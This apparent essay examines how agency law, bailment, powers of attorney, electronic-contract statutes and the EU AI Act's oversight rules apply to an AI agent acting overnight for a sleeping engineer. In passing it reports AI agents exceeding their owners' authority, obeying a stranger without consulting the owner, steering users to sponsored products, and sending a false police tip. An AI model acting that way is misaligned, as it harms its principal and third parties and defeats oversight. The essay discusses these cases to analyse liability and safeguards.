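In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), London fur dealers had bought furs for a customer in Bucharest. The First World War cut them off from him, which met the condition about contact, and they sold the furs while their value was rising. The judge held them liable because they could have stored the furs until the war ended and had not sold them in good faith. Under this approach, the hosting company should choose a holding action where one exists. It would also have trouble proving good faith if its agent had moved the engineer to the company's own most expensive plan. A program has no good faith of its own in the usual sense, so a court would probably examine the company's instructions to it and what the company stood to gain.

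The third case began when the *Winson*, a ship carrying wheat to India, ran aground in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover because it would otherwise have spoiled. The wheat's owner knew about the storage but gave no instructions, and later refused to pay $110,982 of the cost. In *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the House of Lords held that the owner had to pay.

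The owner had argued that the salvors could have contacted it at any time. Lord Diplock answered that the law requires contact to be impossible only when someone contracts with an outsider in the owner's name. The salvors had hired the storage in their own name and wanted the owner to repay them, so it was enough that the owner had failed to give instructions. The UK Supreme Court later explained in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) that the *Winson* was a decision about bailment, the law of holding other people's goods, not agency of necessity. A person left holding the goods must take reasonable care of them and can charge the owner the reasonable cost of doing so.

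By analogy, a hosting company that moved the engineer's records to its own spare disk might recover its costs if she simply didn't reply. It would need a much stronger case to justify signing a contract with another provider in her name. Even its claim for costs is uncertain, because bailment concerns physical goods. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that a company couldn't keep a client's database as security for unpaid fees, since nobody can physically possess a database.

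Courts keep these exceptions narrow because, as a judge put it in 1886, "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". In *The Choko Star* (1990), the master of a stranded ship hired salvors on behalf of both the shipowner and the cargo owners. He could have asked the cargo owners but didn't, and the Court of Appeal held that they weren't bound by the contract. An international convention has since given masters authority to hire salvors on the cargo owners' behalf, so salvors no longer have to investigate whether anyone could have reached those owners.

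Vollans argues that agency of necessity has a basic weakness, which is that the other party to a contract can rely on the doctrine only if all its conditions hold, but cannot check whether the principal was really unreachable. A storage provider dealing with an AI agent at three in the morning would have the same problem. The doctrine may protect an operator after an unforeseen emergency, but it is a poor substitute for a written grant of authority that the provider can check.

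### When the principal dies or loses capacity

Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal died or lost mental capacity, even if the agent didn't know. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), English solicitors kept defending a lawsuit for a client without knowing he had become insane. The Court of Appeal made them personally pay the other side's costs because they had claimed authority they no longer had. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, the agent's actual authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death or incapacity. The difference would matter to a company whose AI agent kept paying a customer's bills for weeks after she died.

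The traditional rule also removed the agent's authority just when the principal most needed help. In the 1950s, American states began to let people sign durable powers of attorney, which name someone to manage the principal's affairs and remain valid if she loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted, a power is durable unless the document provides otherwise. It still ends when the principal dies, and the person administering her estate then takes over.

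A springing power of attorney takes effect only when a stated event happens, usually the principal's incapacity. It appeals to people who don't want to hand over control while they are well, but someone has to prove the event has happened. Doctors may be reluctant to certify incapacity, or may think privacy rules stop them from disclosing it. The principal's capacity may also change from day to day. A bank that doubts the certificate may ask for another, and the principal's bills go unpaid in the meantime. Florida stopped recognising newly signed springing powers in October 2011.

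The 2006 Act deals with some of these difficulties. It lets the principal name the person who decides whether she is incapacitated, and that person can obtain her medical information. If she named nobody, a doctor or psychologist can decide. The Act also counts her as incapacitated if she can't manage her affairs because she is missing, detained, or abroad and unable to return, and in those cases a lawyer, judge or suitable official can decide.

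Many lawyers recommend giving someone the principal trusts a power that takes effect immediately. This avoids the need to prove incapacity but makes abuse easier. The engineer's storage note resembles a springing power, although missed calls are much easier to establish than incapacity. The agent's permission to restart a stalled web server is more like an immediate power, because it has no trigger.

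A program can't hold a power of attorney. If the engineer wants someone to take charge of her agent after a stroke, she should give a person a durable power that covers it. Otherwise, the deputy she named in her one-night grant could lose the legal authority to act for her when she falls ill. If a company owns the shop, the company is the principal and survives her, but somebody still needs authority to act for it.

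### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the United States, the engineer can't get out of a contract merely because a program made it while she slept. Every state except New York, which has its own law on electronic transactions, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under it, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed their actions. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. She would therefore probably have to pay for the $400 rental, as if she had ordered it on the provider's website.

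The Act's rule about mistakes wouldn't help her here. It lets an individual undo her own error in dealing with somebody else's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it, but it doesn't cover an error that her own program makes on her behalf. The drafters mostly had programs with fixed instructions in mind, although they expected that more autonomous ones might appear and left courts to adapt to them.

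Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a contract of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 ran a trading program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, and its programmer had set a price for the program to use when it couldn't find enough market data. One night in April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off the data, and the program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program only did what he had written, and found that he hadn't known of any mistake.

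A court that took this approach to an AI agent would examine what the engineer knew and wrote before she went to bed. But her note explains the agent's behaviour much less fully than the trading program's code explained the program's. If the agent noticed that a price was an obvious mistake and accepted it anyway, the court would have to decide whether to treat her as having known about the mistake.

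American rulings from 2025 and 2026 concern related questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says he received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge had earlier allowed a claim that Workday, which makes software for screening applicants, was acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the case go ahead on behalf of other older applicants too. She treated the company, not its program, as the possible agent.

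In March 2026 another federal judge in California ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its Comet browser agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, which it had been doing with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning is upheld, the engineer's grant alone won't allow her agent to use a website whose owner has forbidden it. Neither case decides who pays when an agent exceeds its limits while its principal is asleep.

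### Loyalty and care

A human agent owes duties to the principal, and these matter most when the principal can't supervise the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses these duties to analyse AI systems, without arguing that agency law directly applies to them. The *Restatement* states that, "at present", computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Legal scholars disagree about whether that should change.

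Under the *Restatement*, an agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably have meant them, tell her facts she would want to know, and keep accounts. He must also be loyal, so she doesn't need a separate rule against every way he might exploit a gap in her instructions. If an AI agent can't be trusted in the same way, she has to write more of the limits into her instructions or have another system enforce them.

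Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI systems can't meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. A human agent usually answers to one principal, but the company that trained a model, the one that hosts it and the developer who built the product all influence what an AI agent does for its user. The paper cites tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request involving her files, but complied without asking her. There is also no settled professional standard for judging whether a program has taken enough care. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a program, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

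This is a strong argument against treating the program itself as the legal agent. The user and the companies involved can still owe duties, but how to divide the loss between them is a harder question. Kolt warns that applying agency law carelessly could reward neglect. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how closely the principal controls the agent, so an operator might reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less.

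He suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The *Restatement* already makes a principal liable for harm caused by her own negligence in choosing or supervising an agent. By that standard, going to sleep wouldn't be negligent in itself, but leaving an agent able to delete customers' data, with no outside limit on that power, might be. This liability covers only foreseeable harm, a restriction Kolt doubts is suited to AI agents because their behaviour is hard to predict. For example, a shop owner might not foresee that her agent would send false information to the police, but the person it accused would still need somebody to answer for the harm.

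### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure safely. An agent that moves an online shop's records would not normally count. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

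Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Advance authorisation could meet part of Article 14. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, although for most remote biometric identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A written grant could define what the system may do alone, and a tested fallback could bring it to a safe state. But the manager who wrote the grant can't stop the system while she is asleep, so a company running a high-risk agent overnight would probably need someone on duty who can intervene, even if that person never has to approve anything. Because the oversight measures must match the risk, the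 system's autonomy and the setting, regulators might accept a slower response where mistakes do little harm. A grant and an alarm on a sleeping manager's phone are unlikely to be enough where a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone within minutes.

### Records for the principal's return

When the engineer wakes, she has to decide whether to accept what the agent did, try to undo it or claim compensation from someone. Each decision needs different records:

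| What she has to decide | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within the grant? | The version of the grant in force, the evidence for each trigger, and the times of the agent's requests and actions |
| Should she accept a contract it made? | The full terms, the price, the other party, and anything the agent told that party about its authority |
| Can she reverse an action? | The state of the system before and after, the steps for undoing it, any cancellation deadline, and what now depends on it |
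| Is someone else responsible? | The model and software versions, the settings, and which system or person allowed the action |

She should read the records before she uses anything the agent bought. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon, a buyer rejected a contract because his agent had made it without authority. The agent later took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to him, and the buyer dealt with them and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court held that he had ratified the contract. If the engineer tells the provider that she rejects the $400 plan but keeps her orders on it all week, she may lose any right to object.

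A principal normally ratifies a whole transaction or none of it, so if her agent bought storage with a two-year minimum term, she can't keep the storage and refuse the term. Ratification generally binds her only if she knew the important facts, so there is good reason for the log to include the terms themselves instead of the agent's summary. Under the *Restatement*, ratifying an agent's wrongful act can also make the principal liable for the harm the act did to others, so if the agent copied a competitor's customer list, she should get legal advice before using it.

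Rejecting a transaction doesn't always undo it. If the electronic transactions law binds her to a contract, she can cancel only as the contract's terms or some other law allow. The morning report should therefore begin with whatever she will soon be unable to reverse. For example, a contract that the provider lets her cancel until nine should be listed above forty routine restarts. Actions that affect strangers should also come near the top, since the false police tip went unnoticed for two months.

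The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. A separate server can record its requests and the replies from outside services, and the engineer can compare these with the provider's own receipts. The agent's written reasoning may help her find a mistake, but Kolt cautions that it may not reflect how the agent reached a decision. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, which providers and users must generally keep for at least six months. The engineer should keep hers at least until the contracts have ended and the deadline for claims has passed, and she should remove any customers' personal details she doesn't need.
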